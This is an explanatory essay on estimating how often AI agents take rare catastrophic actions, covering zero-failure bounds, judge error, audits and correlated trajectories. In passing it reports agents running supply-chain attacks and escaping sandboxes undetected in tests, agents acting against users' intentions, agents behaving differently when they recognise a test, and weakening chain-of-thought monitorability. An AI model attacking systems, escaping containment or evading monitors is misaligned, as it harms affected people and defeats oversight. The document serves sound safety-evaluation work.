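# Estimating how often AI agents take rare catastrophic actions

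## The problem, and what counting failures can show

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools. It reads a task, takes an action such as running a command, editing a file or sending an email, reads the result, and continues until the task ends. A trajectory is one complete run of an agent on one task, including every message, tool call and observation. Developers test agents by collecting trajectories in a controlled environment and checking each one for bad behaviour.

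Most bad behaviour is tolerable at some low frequency. A coding agent that writes a faulty function once in fifty tasks can still be useful, because somebody finds and fixes the fault. An action is catastrophic if even one occurrence is too many. Examples are wiping a company's production database together with its backups, and copying a model's own weights to an outside server. The harmful event is the precisely defined action under study, and a trajectory either contains it or does not. Its rate is the probability that a trajectory drawn from a stated population contains it. The population that ultimately matters is the deployment distribution, which is the mix of tasks, users and environments the agent will meet in real use.

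A catastrophic action may be so rare that no practical test shows it even once, yet common enough that it will happen after release. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that evaluation sets for language models in general hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. The basic statistics for this problem come from surgeons and drug regulators, who faced a smaller version of it decades earlier.

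### Small rates at large scale

Write p for the rate and N for the number of trajectories in deployment. If the trajectories are independent, each one avoids the harmful event with probability 1 − p, and all N avoid it with probability (1 − p)^N. So

P(at least one event) = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

For small p this is very nearly 1 − e^(−pN), where pN is the expected number of events. The chance of at least one event is about 1% when pN is 0.01 and about 95% when pN is 3.

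*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that answers 1 million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful output. On average, the model produces one harmful output a day. A footnote in the paper also gives the chance of at least one harmful output in a day as 1, but it is 63%, because some days have more than one and about 37% have none. Over a week, the chance of at least one is 99.9%.

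The agent may be far more dangerous on some tasks than on others. If trajectory i has its own probability p_i, the chance of at least one event is 1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2)…(1 − p_N), which Jones and colleagues call the aggregate risk. When every p_i is small, the aggregate risk depends almost entirely on their sum. A rate of one in a million may mean that every task carries a tiny risk, or that one task in 10,000 carries a risk of 1%. The expected number of events a month is the same in both cases, but they need quite different tests.

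Low but non-zero probabilities of this kind are common in current models. Angell and colleagues gave five safety-trained models 313 plainly harmful requests, without trying to get around the training. With greedy decoding, where the model always picks the most likely next token, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers per request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the model with the fewest harmful answers, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. A tester who sampled one answer per request would have missed most of the requests that produced a harmful answer in the larger sample. These figures do not carry over to agents, because they come from single replies to harmful requests rather than agent trajectories.

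### The bound from a test without failures

Suppose a developer collects n independent trajectories and none contains the harmful event. The observed frequency is zero, but that doesn't show that the true rate is zero. A more useful summary is an upper confidence bound, a number computed from the test data by a procedure whose result falls below the true rate in at most a share δ of repetitions. For a 95% bound, δ is 0.05.

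At a true rate p, a test of n trajectories comes out clean with probability (1 − p)^n, which falls as p rises. Set it equal to δ and solve:

(1 − p)^n = δ, so p = 1 − δ^(1/n).

That value is the bound, since any higher rate would have produced a clean test less than 5% of the time. The guarantee holds because a clean test gives a false bound only if the true rate is above 1 − δ^(1/n), and at any such rate a clean test has probability below δ.

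Taking logarithms simplifies the bound. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is −2.996, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, so the 95% bound is about 3/n. Medical statisticians call this the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) presented the rule to surgeons, taking it from a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. They noted that even at n = 20 the approximation gives 15%, compared with the exact value of 14%. Drug-safety staff use the rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial, and regulators require it, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of that practice.

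The formula requires the tester to fix n before looking at any outcomes. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026), which applies the bound to false alarms by a detector of AI-written text, warns that stopping in response to the outcomes needs a different, sequential procedure. The formula therefore does not apply when a developer finds a failure, patches the agent and restarts the count until a run comes out clean. The paper also points out that the bound is not a posterior probability. The 95% describes how often the procedure works over many repeated tests. Saying that this particular agent has a 95% chance of a rate below 3/n would require some prior opinion about the rate.

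When a few trajectories do fail, the same reasoning applies with a longer sum. The Clopper-Pearson bound, named after the two statisticians who introduced it, is the value of p at which a test of n trajectories would show k or fewer failures with probability exactly δ:

Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(n, i) p^i (1 − p)^(n−i) = δ,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i trajectories out of n. With k = 0 only the term (1 − p)^n survives and the earlier formula returns. There is no simple closed form for other k, but any statistics package solves the equation, and for small rates the 95% answer is about 4.7/n for one failure, 6.3/n for two and 17/n for ten.

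Papers differ in how they allocate δ. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) applies Clopper-Pearson to the probability that a model answers one fixed prompt harmfully. It computes both a lower and an upper bound and allocates half of δ to each, so the upper bound after n tests with no failures becomes 1 − (δ/2)^(1/n), or about 3.7/n at 95% confidence. Comparing published bounds therefore requires checking whether each is one-sided or two-sided. The paper's plots show the bound jumping with each new failure and then falling slowly until the next, so adding data can temporarily make it worse.

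### What counting costs

The formula can also be solved for the number of clean trajectories needed to bring the bound down to a target. *CORE-RL* (2026), which studies policies trained by reinforcement learning, gives a figure of about 45 clean trajectories to certify a rate below 5% at 90% confidence. At 95% confidence, a rate below 1% requires 299, and a rate below one in 1,000 requires 2,995. Each further tenfold reduction in the rate requires about ten times as many trajectories, so a bound of one in a million requires about 3 million.

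Raising the confidence level requires comparatively few extra trajectories. The 3 in the rule of three becomes 4.6 at 99% and 6.9 at 99.9%, so a 99.9% bound takes a little over twice as many trajectories as a 95% bound at the same rate. Observed failures can add more. At 95% confidence, a single failure raises the requirement for a rate of one in 1,000 from 2,995 trajectories to about 4,740. *CORE-RL* notes that the requirement rises steeply as the observed frequency approaches the target, because the test then has to distinguish two nearly equal numbers.

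Estimating a rate takes far more trajectories than bounding it. If k of n independent trajectories fail, the estimate k/n has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true failure rate. For small p, dividing by p gives a relative standard error of about 1/√(np), where np is the expected number of failures. A relative standard error of 10% therefore takes about 100 failures, or 100/p trajectories, which is 100 million when p is one in a million. Precision has to be set relative to the rate because a margin of plus or minus 0.1 percentage points is a thousand times larger than a rate of one in a million. McGrath and Burke (2021) make this argument in general in *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events*. They also find that four standard interval formulas, including Clopper-Pearson, perform similarly once precision is defined this way, so switching formulas won't make up for a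 small sample.

Counting works well when events are common. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) cites OpenAI's o1 system card, which reports that a deception monitor flagged 0.17% of responses to 100,000 synthetic prompts. At one response per prompt, that is about 170 flagged responses, with a relative standard error near 8%. For a behaviour a thousand times rarer, the same number of prompts would most likely have produced no cases.

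### "We saw none" and "the rate is below x"

When a test finds no failures, developers often report only the zero, without an upper bound on the failure rate. Reichherzer and colleagues cite a study of training against scheming, by Schoen and colleagues (2025), that found no misgrading by a specially trained version of OpenAI's o4-mini in 2,800 trajectories. If those trajectories are treated as independent, the 95% upper bound on the misgrading rate is about 1.1 in 1,000, so a million similar trajectories could contain around 1,100 cases. Readers can't calculate a bound from a reported share of 0.0% unless they also know the number of samples.

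Surgeons had the same habit. Eypasch and colleagues collected well-known reports on keyhole removal of the appendix and gall bladder, none of which recorded an injury to a major blood vessel that caused death or the loss of a limb. Depending on the size of the series, the 95% upper limit on the rate of these injuries ranged from 4 to 120 per 1,000 operations. At least one of those reports had already called the technique the method of choice.

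To interpret a test with no failures, it helps to ask how often a dangerous agent would produce the same result. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) tabulates this for public safety benchmarks. A model that fails on one in 1,000 harmful prompts would pass all 520 prompts in AdvBench, a widely used benchmark, 59% of the time. At a failure rate of one in 10,000, it would pass them all 95% of the time. Kaur also shows that a clean result barely helps distinguish a rate of one in 1,000 from half that rate, since it is 0.77 times as likely at the higher rate as at the lower. But a clean result is strong evidence against a rate as high as 1%, because a model with that rate would pass all 520 prompts only 0.5% of the time. Kaur argues, rightly it seems, that a clean result is informative about a range of failure rates that anyone can compute before running the test.

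Bounds also work poorly for comparing two agents. Reichherzer and colleagues fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to write a comparison of two secret tokens in a safe way, and wanted to know whether this had made the unsafe version rarer. When they sampled two thousand trajectories from the original model and two thousand from the fine-tuned one, they typically saw no failures in either. That bounds both failure rates at 0.15% but doesn't show which is lower. Telling the rates apart by direct counting took a few hundred thousand trajectories. Much of their paper concerns a more efficient method, which samples from an altered model that fails more often.

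Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) argue in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* that an upper bound should not be used as a best guess. In an example they take from Hanley and Lippman-Hand, an X-ray contrast agent is known to cause a serious reaction in 0.15% of patients, and a new agent has caused none in 167. The rule of three puts the new agent's risk at up to 1.8%, twelve times the known risk of the old one, and few radiologists would consider that a sensible estimate. Winkler and colleagues would start instead from a prior distribution, a statement of what rates seemed plausible before the data came in. With a prior centred on the old agent's 0.15%, the 167 patients without a serious reaction lower the mean estimate to 0.022%, and the rate then has a 95% probability of being below 0.11%.

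They also show that overestimating a rate to be cautious can backfire. The newborn daughter of one of them was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Her calculated chance of having the disease was 1.8% using the rule-of-three bound for the test's false-positive rate, but 5.3% using their own lower estimate, so the supposedly cautious bound made the disease look less likely.

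For catastrophic actions by agents, it is at least clear that understating the rate is worse than overstating it, because an overstatement causes delay and an understatement can allow a catastrophe. The Bayesian alternative also has less data to draw on here. The radiologists had a long record for the old contrast agent, but a developer rarely has anything comparable for a new model. Without such a record, much of the answer depends on the choice of prior, as Winkler and colleagues themselves stress. For the contrast agent, priors that textbooks describe as uninformative gave 95% values ranging from close to zero to 1.8%. The confidence bound is crude, but it doesn't depend on a prior that nobody can check.

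### An example: 20,000 clean trajectories

Suppose a developer runs an agent 50 times on each of 400 test tasks, and none of the 20,000 trajectories contains the harmful event. The simple bound on the event's rate is 3/20,000, or 1.5 × 10⁻⁴. The developer plans a deployment of 1 million trajectories a month, and at that volume the bound still allows about 150 events a month.

| True rate | Chance that all 20,000 test trajectories are clean | Expected events per month | Chance of at least one event in a month |
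|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2 in a billion | 1,000 | near certainty |
| 1 in 10,000 | 13.5% | 100 | near certainty |
| 1 in 100,000 | 82% | 10 | 99.995% |
| 1 in a million | 98% | 1 | 63% |
| 1 in 10 million | 99.8% | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1 in 100 million | 99.98% | 0.01 | 1% |

The test is most informative about the higher rates in the table. A clean result all but excludes a rate of one in 1,000, and it is six times as likely at one in 100,000 as at one in 10,000. But it hardly helps to distinguish between the lower rates, since it is only 1.2 times as likely at one in a million as at one in 100,000, even though the people affected would face one event a month at the lower rate and ten at the higher.

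The bound would have risen modestly, to about 2.4 × 10⁻⁴, if the test had turned up one harmful trajectory, and to 8.5 × 10⁻⁴ if it had turned up ten. A test of 20,000 trajectories with no failures is statistically close to one with a single failure, even if it looks more reassuring in a report.

Suppose the developer wants at most a 1% chance of any event in the first month. The rate then has to be no more than about one in 100 million, and showing that by counting takes roughly 300 million trajectories with no events, 300 times the month's deployment. If a test the same size as the deployment produces no events, it shows only that the expected number of events in deployment is at most three. The test therefore has to be many times larger than the deployment to show that an event is unlikely.

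### Independence, exchangeability and hazard

Everything so far has assumed that trajectories are independent. The methods that replace simple counting often need only the weaker assumption that trajectories are exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution is the same in any order. Independent draws from one population meet this condition, but so can dependent trajectories. For example, suppose one test run in ten has a configuration fault that gives each trajectory a 1% chance of harm, and that harm is impossible without the fault. The trajectories are exchangeable because the fault affects them all equally. They are not independent, because the first harmful one reveals the fault and so makes harm more likely in every later one. Exchangeability fails when something changes during the run, for instance when the agent keeps a memory between tasks or the developer updates the model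 halfway through.

The hazard is the probability that the next trajectory contains the harmful event, given all the earlier ones. For independent draws from an unchanging population, it always equals the rate p. In the example with the fault, it starts at one in 1,000, rises to one in 100 after the first harmful trajectory, and falls gradually during a long clean run. The probability of getting through N trajectories without an event is the product (1 − h_1)(1 − h_2)…(1 − h_N), where h_t is the hazard for trajectory t when all the earlier ones were clean. The formula (1 − p)^N is the special case in which the hazard stays constant at p.

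*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) shows that testing each step of a dangerous task separately can understate the chance that an agent completes the whole task. It studies tasks with ordered steps, such as an agent setting up its own infrastructure, and the test starts the agent from a prepared state before each step. Suppose a task has two steps and the agent keeps its progress between them. In one campaign of attempts in 100, a hidden circumstance makes every attempt succeed. In the rest, every attempt fails. Tests from fresh starts would find a 1% success rate at each step, and multiplying the two rates gives a 1 in 10,000 chance that the agent completes both steps in two attempts. The actual chance is 1 in 100, because success at the first step means that the circumstance is present and the second attempt will succeed too. The paper's guarantee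 therefore needs a limit on the success rate that holds after every possible history, not just on average. The paper states that the test does not check whether such a limit holds.

Even under that assumption, the number of attempts a clean record covers depends on whether the agent must start over after each failure. In their illustration, ten failed attempts at each of four steps are enough to show, with 97.5% confidence, that the probability of completing the task is at most 1%. That bound covers a campaign of up to 169 attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but only 10 if the agent keeps each step it has passed.

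### How the simple bound can mislead

In the example, the 20,000 trajectories come from only 400 tasks. If the agent's behaviour depends mostly on the task, the fiftieth run on a task adds little to the first 49. In the extreme case, where the task alone determines whether harm occurs, the developer has 400 observations rather than 20,000. The bound becomes 0.75%, which allows 7,500 events a month instead of 150. The correct figure lies between these two, and survey statisticians have a correction for estimating it, called the design effect. Shared system prompts, tools and simulated users can also make trajectories from different tasks correlated.

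Another problem is that the agent's future users didn't choose the 400 tasks, so the test set may omit some kinds of task they will give it. Suppose one deployed task in 1,000 is of a missing kind, and the agent causes harm on half of those. Those tasks alone would produce a harm rate of 5 × 10⁻⁴ in deployment, more than three times the bound, and running the same test set for longer would never reveal it. Kaur makes the general point that a clean result on one distribution of prompts puts no limit on the harm rate under another unless some further assumption links them. The problem gets worse when the tester picks new tasks based on earlier results, and when hostile users search for whatever makes the agent fail.

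Finally, the agent may behave differently because it detects a test. Simulated companies, placeholder names and suspiciously convenient opportunities for misconduct can all reveal a test. An agent that takes the harmful action only when it judges the situation to be real will never take it in a test it recognises. Going from 20,000 to 20 million trajectories in the same recognisable environment would shrink the computed bound a thousandfold but leave the deployment rate as uncertain as before.

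## Defining the harmful event and allowing for a judge's mistakes

The 3/n bound for a clean test assumes that the developer knows exactly what counts as the harmful event and labels every trajectory correctly. Neither is easy when an agent takes hundreds of steps, and an error in either can change the result by a factor of ten.

### Attempt, completed action or damage

The developer can count attempts at a harmful action, completed actions or the actual damage. For example, an agent may try to delete a production database but lack the permission, or it may succeed but do no lasting damage because somebody restores a backup. The developer should choose what to count before collecting any data, because anyone who has already read the trajectories can adjust the definition to exclude an inconvenient one.

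Damage requires a completed action, which requires an attempt, so an upper bound on the rate of attempts also bounds the rates of completed actions and damage. Attempts are also safer to study. For *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, used language models to simulate an entire cybersecurity test around OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. UK AISI switched off the filters that normally block attacks so it could measure what the model would attempt. The model carried out supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on, in 29.2% of the simulations, as Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*. The rate of actual damage was zero only because nothing in the simulation was real. In an earlier test with internet access,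 agents acted against real people and systems in a small number of runs, according to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

Definitions that refer to motive, such as "deliberate sabotage", are much harder to apply. An agent that writes insecure code may have made a mistake or planted a weakness, and the code looks the same either way. It is usually better to define a catastrophic action by the command and its effect, for example "runs a command that would delete the production database, whether or not it succeeds". A program can often check whether such an event occurred. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use tools, compares the state of the environment before and after a run.

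### Units and populations

Suppose a log holds 1,000 trajectories, five from each of 200 users. Each trajectory has 50 steps and lasts half an hour. Four trajectories, from two users, contain the harmful action. The agent takes the action once in each of three trajectories and 17 times in the fourth.

| Unit | Count in the log | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Step | 20 of 50,000 | 0.04% |
| Trajectory | 4 of 1,000 | 0.4% |
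| User | 2 of 200 | 1% |
| Hour | 4 harmful trajectories in 500 hours | 0.8 per 100 hours |

Mistaking the per-step rate for the per-trajectory rate underestimates the risk tenfold. Multiplying the per-step rate by 50 steps gives 2%, which is five times the true per-trajectory rate, because the harmful steps cluster in one run. Converting between the two rates therefore requires the log itself. When the rate is measured per trajectory, the run with 17 harmful steps counts once.

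The rate also needs a stated population: which tasks and users, which version of the model, which tools, and whether safeguards are on. For instance, in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI forecasts misaligned behaviour specifically for its internal coding traffic. In another UK AISI test, models tried to break out of a weak simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what an agent can reach. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 got out without triggering an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out. But it refused to try in 64% of all episodes, according to the Chinese news site ifeng Tech (凤凰网科技), in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all episodes. Both rates are valid, but for different populations. A developer whose users will rarely ask for a breakout needs a third rate, measured on ordinary tasks.

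### False alarms swamp a small rate

A judge is the person, program or model that decides whether a trajectory contained the harmful event. Its sensitivity s is the probability that it flags a trajectory that does contain the event, and its false-positive rate f is the probability that it flags one that does not. If p is the true rate, the flagged rate is

q = sp + f(1 − p).

If the event occurs in a fraction p = 10⁻⁵ of trajectories, about 10 in a million contain it. Even a judge that catches all 10 will also flag about 1,000 harmless trajectories if its false positive rate is f = 10⁻³, so about 99% of its flags will be false.

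A false-positive rate of 10⁻³ would be very good for an automated judge. *AgentForesight* (2026) measured false alarms on safe agent runs and found rates of 2.4% for a model trained for the task, 86% for GPT-4.1 and 98% for a small open model. These auditors had to judge runs still in progress, which is presumably harder than labelling finished ones. Still, at a rate of 2.4%, a million trajectories would produce about 24,000 false flags alongside the ten real events.

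Solving the equation for p gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

p = (q − f)/(s − f).

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language-model judges. They estimate s from m₁ known positives and f from m₀ known negatives, and derive an approximate variance for the corrected rate that includes the error in both estimates:

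[q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + p² s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s − f)².

This works well for the common outcomes they study, but it is too imprecise for rare events. When p is tiny, the last term nearly vanishes and the middle one is about f/m₀. With f = 10⁻³ and 10,000 trajectories known to be harmless, the standard error from that term alone is about 3 × 10⁻⁴, some 30 times the rate of 10⁻⁵ that the developer wants to measure. Reducing it to 10⁻⁵ would take ten million such trajectories. Leaving out the correction doesn't help either, because the raw flagged rate can't fall much below f however safe the agent is.

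Rafe and Das (2026), in *Counting the Uncounted*, had the same problem searching 5 million Texas police reports for crashes involving a pregnant person, which make up about one in a thousand reports. They describe applying the correction to the whole collection as "invalid rather than merely imprecise", and applied it only to reports flagged by a keyword search, 78% of which were real cases. For agents, the simplest remedy is to have people read every flagged trajectory. A thousand is a manageable number, and if the readers are reliable, their review removes the false alarms from the count.

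### Missed events inflate the bound

Reading the flags doesn't reveal events that the judge missed. If events occur at rate p and the judge catches a fraction s of them, the rate of confirmed events is sp. A clean result therefore bounds sp at 3/n and p at 3/(sn), so the bound on p doubles if the judge catches only half of all events.

The developer has to estimate s too, usually by running the judge on trajectories known to contain the event. Suppose it flags 27 out of 30. The observed sensitivity is 90%, but 30 cases leave a good deal of room for luck. The final bound is safe if the limits on s and on sp both hold, so one way to keep 95% confidence overall is to allow each a 2.5% chance of error. The Clopper-Pearson method then gives a lower limit of 73.5% for s, and the clean-test bound on sp rises from 3/n to 3.7/n. Together,

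p ≤ 3.7/(0.735n), or about 5/n.

For the earlier example of 20,000 clean trajectories, the bound rises from 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ to 2.5 × 10⁻⁴, which allows 250 events a month instead of 150. Ten times as many known positives with the same 90% success rate would lower the bound only to 4.3/n, so the sampling error in s raises it fairly modestly. The bound would be off by far more if the judge's sensitivity to the real events were 10% when the known positives suggested 90%.

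### Auditing the unflagged trajectories

A two-stage audit checks directly for events the judge missed. Reviewers read every flagged trajectory and a random sample of the unflagged ones. Suppose the judge flags 1,000 of a million trajectories, and reviewers confirm nine events among them. They then read 2,000 of the remaining 999,000 and find no events. This sample is a zero-failure test with n = 2,000, so it bounds the rate of missed events at 0.15%. The judge could therefore have missed up to about 1,500 events, compared with the nine confirmed. Reviewers would need to read about 300,000 unflagged trajectories to show that the judge missed no more than about ten.

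Unflagged cases tend to account for most of the uncertainty, even when the condition is common. In *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026), experts looked for faulty reference answers in a database benchmark. They checked all 73 flagged questions and samples of the rest, and three quarters of the variance in their estimate came from questions that nobody had examined before. Many audits check only the flagged cases, so they can't detect the cases that the flags missed. In *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026), an AI flagged job advertisements that offered remote work. About 95% of its flags were correct, but an estimate that relied on them was nearly 40% too low, because the AI missed about 22 remote jobs for every one it wrongly included.

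Rafe and Das were able to run a large second stage. Their keyword search flagged 6,840 reports, and a model confirmed 5,333 of them. The same model then read 499,306 reports that the search had not flagged, and people checked every case it marked as positive or borderline. The final estimate was 5,467 crashes, only 134 more than the first stage had confirmed. Police officers' plain wording helped the search, since the letters "pregnan" alone matched 5,318 of the flagged reports. Harmful actions by agents have no such keyword, and a model reading the unflagged trajectories may miss the same events that the first judge missed.

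Reviewers can use their time better by sampling more heavily where the judge was unsure, then weighting each case by the inverse of its chance of selection. Rafe and Das did this among their flagged reports. This method finds near misses efficiently, but it doesn't help find events that the judge confidently scored as harmless. *BLINDSPOT* sends a trajectory to human review when its automated judges disagree or have low confidence, among other triggers, so a mistake they all share can go unreviewed.

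Reviewers should also work without knowing the judge's verdict, as they did for Rafe and Das. *BLINDSPOT* gives its reviewers a form that includes the automated judges' labels and confidence scores. That may help settle a disputed case, but it makes the review less useful as an independent check on the judges.

### Asking the same judge again

Running a model judge ten times on each trajectory is cheaper than hiring reviewers, but it adds surprisingly little. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, collected 52,500 judgments from seven open models, which had to decide whether an answer to a reasoning question was correct. Each model judged each answer ten times. If ρ is the correlation between two ratings of the same item, N ratings are worth

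N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones, and no number of ratings can be worth more than 1/ρ. On the benchmark's main set ρ was between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten ratings were worth between 1.07 and 1.81. The models mostly repeated their mistakes.

Treating a judge's repeated ratings as independent gave badly overconfident results. Zhang and Martinez fitted a standard statistical model that infers a judge's error rates from these ratings, without human labels. Its 95% intervals for the rate of wrongly accepted answers missed the true value in all 42 combinations of model, prompt and dataset. Human labels helped much more. In the 35 combinations where the judge did better than chance, labelling a tenth of the items cut the average error in the estimated share of correct answers from 12 percentage points to 3, though the way they selected those items somewhat overstates the improvement. The judges were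 small, at 32 billion parameters or fewer, and correct answers were common. The correlation between repeated ratings may differ for a frontier model that reads agent trajectories, but a developer would need to measure it before counting those ratings as extra evidence.

### Less reasoning for the judge to read

Many judges rely on the agent's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), UK AISI reported that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. One of its tests measured the difficulty of the mathematics problems a model can solve without writing out its working. According to ifeng Tech, GPT-6 Astra solved competition problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with at most about 6 minutes for the models tested before it. The accompanying technical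 report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), describes some of the changes as faster than anticipated.

Other groups have found the same trend. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* used a broader set of questions and estimated GPT-5.5's time horizon without chain of thought at about three minutes. It found that this horizon has doubled roughly every year since 2019. Wang, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that models which predict text better also reason better without writing their reasoning down. They expect monitoring through written reasoning to get harder as models scale.

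How much s falls depends on the agent and the event. In *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), the evaluation organisation METR found that when the agent was GPT-5, the share of hidden side tasks that monitors caught was more than 50 percentage points higher if they could see its reasoning. The gain was much smaller for Claude Sonnet 4.5, perhaps because METR saw only summaries of its reasoning, or because monitors already caught it very often from its actions. If a judge's sensitivity dropped from 90% to 40%, the bound would rise from 3.3/n to 7.5/n, even if both sensitivities were known exactly.

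A judge's sensitivity measured on last year's model is therefore a poor guide to its sensitivity on this year's. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) recommends more generally that anyone who uses one set of calibration data for several models should justify doing so. The loss matters less for events that need long reasoning or leave obvious traces. The UK AISI monitor had access only to actions, and it caught nearly all the sandbox escapes that required the most complex actions. The loss also matters less if the event is defined by the state of the environment, because a deleted database is gone regardless of what the agent wrote beforehand.

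### Where known positives come from

All these estimates of s assume that the judge is as likely to catch real events as it is to catch the known positives. For catastrophic actions, this is the weakest assumption in the calculation because hardly any real examples exist.

Real incidents are the most convincing source of test cases, but a collection can include only those that somebody noticed. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents knowingly acted against their users' intentions. In none of them did the agent effectively disable monitoring or erase the evidence, so routine monitoring could have caught them all. METR adds that it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies failed to catch or report. A judge tested on such a collection will look better than it is. Suppose half of all events are obvious and judges catch 90% of them, while the other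 half are subtle and judges catch 10%. The true sensitivity is 50%, but nine in ten of the caught events are obvious, so a judge tested only on caught events would score about 82%.

Developers can also create positives by placing a model in a contrived situation that tempts it to misbehave, or by instructing it to take the harmful action and removing the instruction from the record before the judge sees it. This gives them control over the variety of cases, but a model following orders may explain itself more openly than one acting on its own. Subtler cases are also harder to label if the judge is supposed to detect intent. When the model doesn't state its purpose, human experts may be unable to tell sabotage from an honest mistake, which leaves no reliable label to test the judge against. Events defined by their effects largely avoid this problem, because developers can check the environment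 to see whether the event happened.

Lee and colleagues show that their correction remains unbiased when the calibration and test data differ, as long as s and f stay the same. This result covers changes in how common the event is, but not in what it looks like. A developer can report s separately for each source of known positives and compute the bound from the lowest value. For a kind of event that appears in none of these sources, the only direct evidence is the random sample of unflagged trajectories.

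## Trajectories that are not independent

Even with a perfect judge, the bound of 3/20,000 in the running example holds only if the 50 runs of each task are independent, which they probably aren't. How far the bound has to rise depends on how closely the trajectories are related.

### Where the dependence comes from

The steps in a trajectory depend heavily on one another because each responds to the one before. This is not a problem when we count trajectories rather than steps, because the rule of three requires only that the trajectories be independent of one another.

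Repeated runs of one task share its wording, files and difficulty. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) measured how much this affects whether answers are correct on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require reasoning and tools. They ran two search-equipped models 64 times on each question and computed the intraclass correlation (ρ), the share of total variance that comes from differences between tasks. It ranges from 0, when the task makes no difference, to 1, when the task completely determines the outcome. For GPT-4o, ρ was 0.30 on the hardest questions and 0.56 to 0.66 on the others. For GPT-5, it ranged from 0.63 to 0.77.

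Different tasks can also share a template. In *DiagnosticIQ*, De Silva, Patel and colleagues (2026) generated 6,690 questions about industrial maintenance from 118 expert-written rules, but estimated the effective number of questions at only about 130. A developer who makes hundreds of agent tasks by changing the names and file paths in a few templates also ends up with a much smaller effective sample. If the 400 tasks came from 40 templates, the template might be the proper unit, and 40 clean observations lower the upper bound on the rate only to 7.2%.

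Memory and communication create another kind of dependence, in which one trajectory directly influences another. An agent that keeps notes between tasks can carry a mistaken note into its next hundred trajectories. Agents running in parallel can copy one another if they find any way to communicate.

### The design effect

For repeated runs, the standard correction comes from the variance of the failure count. Suppose each task has m runs. Each run contributes a variance of p(1 − p), and each pair of runs on the same task has a covariance of ρp(1 − p). Since m runs form m(m − 1) ordered pairs, the number of failures on a task has variance

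mp(1 − p) + m(m − 1)ρp(1 − p) = mp(1 − p)[1 + (m − 1)ρ].

If the runs were independent, only the first term would remain. The factor in square brackets is the design effect, a name the survey statistician Leslie Kish introduced in 1965. Dividing the number of trajectories by the design effect gives the effective number of trajectories, which is the number of independent trajectories that would provide the same information. The same formula discounted a judge's repeated ratings of one item.

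With m = 50 and ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.3 = 15.7. The 20,000 trajectories then give only as much information as about 1,270 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ to 3/1,270, or about 2.4 × 10⁻³. In a month of a million trajectories, the expected number of events could be as high as about 2,400, instead of 150.

Running the same tasks more often would barely help, because the effective number of trajectories per task can never exceed 1/ρ. At ρ = 0.3, 400 tasks are equivalent to at most 1,333 independent trajectories, however many times each is run. New tasks would help far more. If the developer had spread the 20,000 trajectories over 2,000 tasks with ten runs each, the design effect would have been 3.7 and the bound about 5.6 × 10⁻⁴. With 20,000 unrelated tasks and one run each, the original bound of 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ would hold for any ρ. Mustahsan and colleagues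 reach the same conclusion for estimating an average score. With 400 runs in total and between-task variance five times the within-task variance, 100 tasks with four runs each give a standard error 68% lower than ten tasks with 40 runs each.

The paper treats a high ρ as good because it means that the agent behaves consistently. But consistent behaviour makes repeated runs uninformative, which makes a rare rate harder to bound. The paper also recommends a standard error that counts every run as independent. If the tasks are a sample from a wider population, as the paper's model assumes, that formula understates the error more than sixfold at ρ = 0.66 and 64 runs per question.

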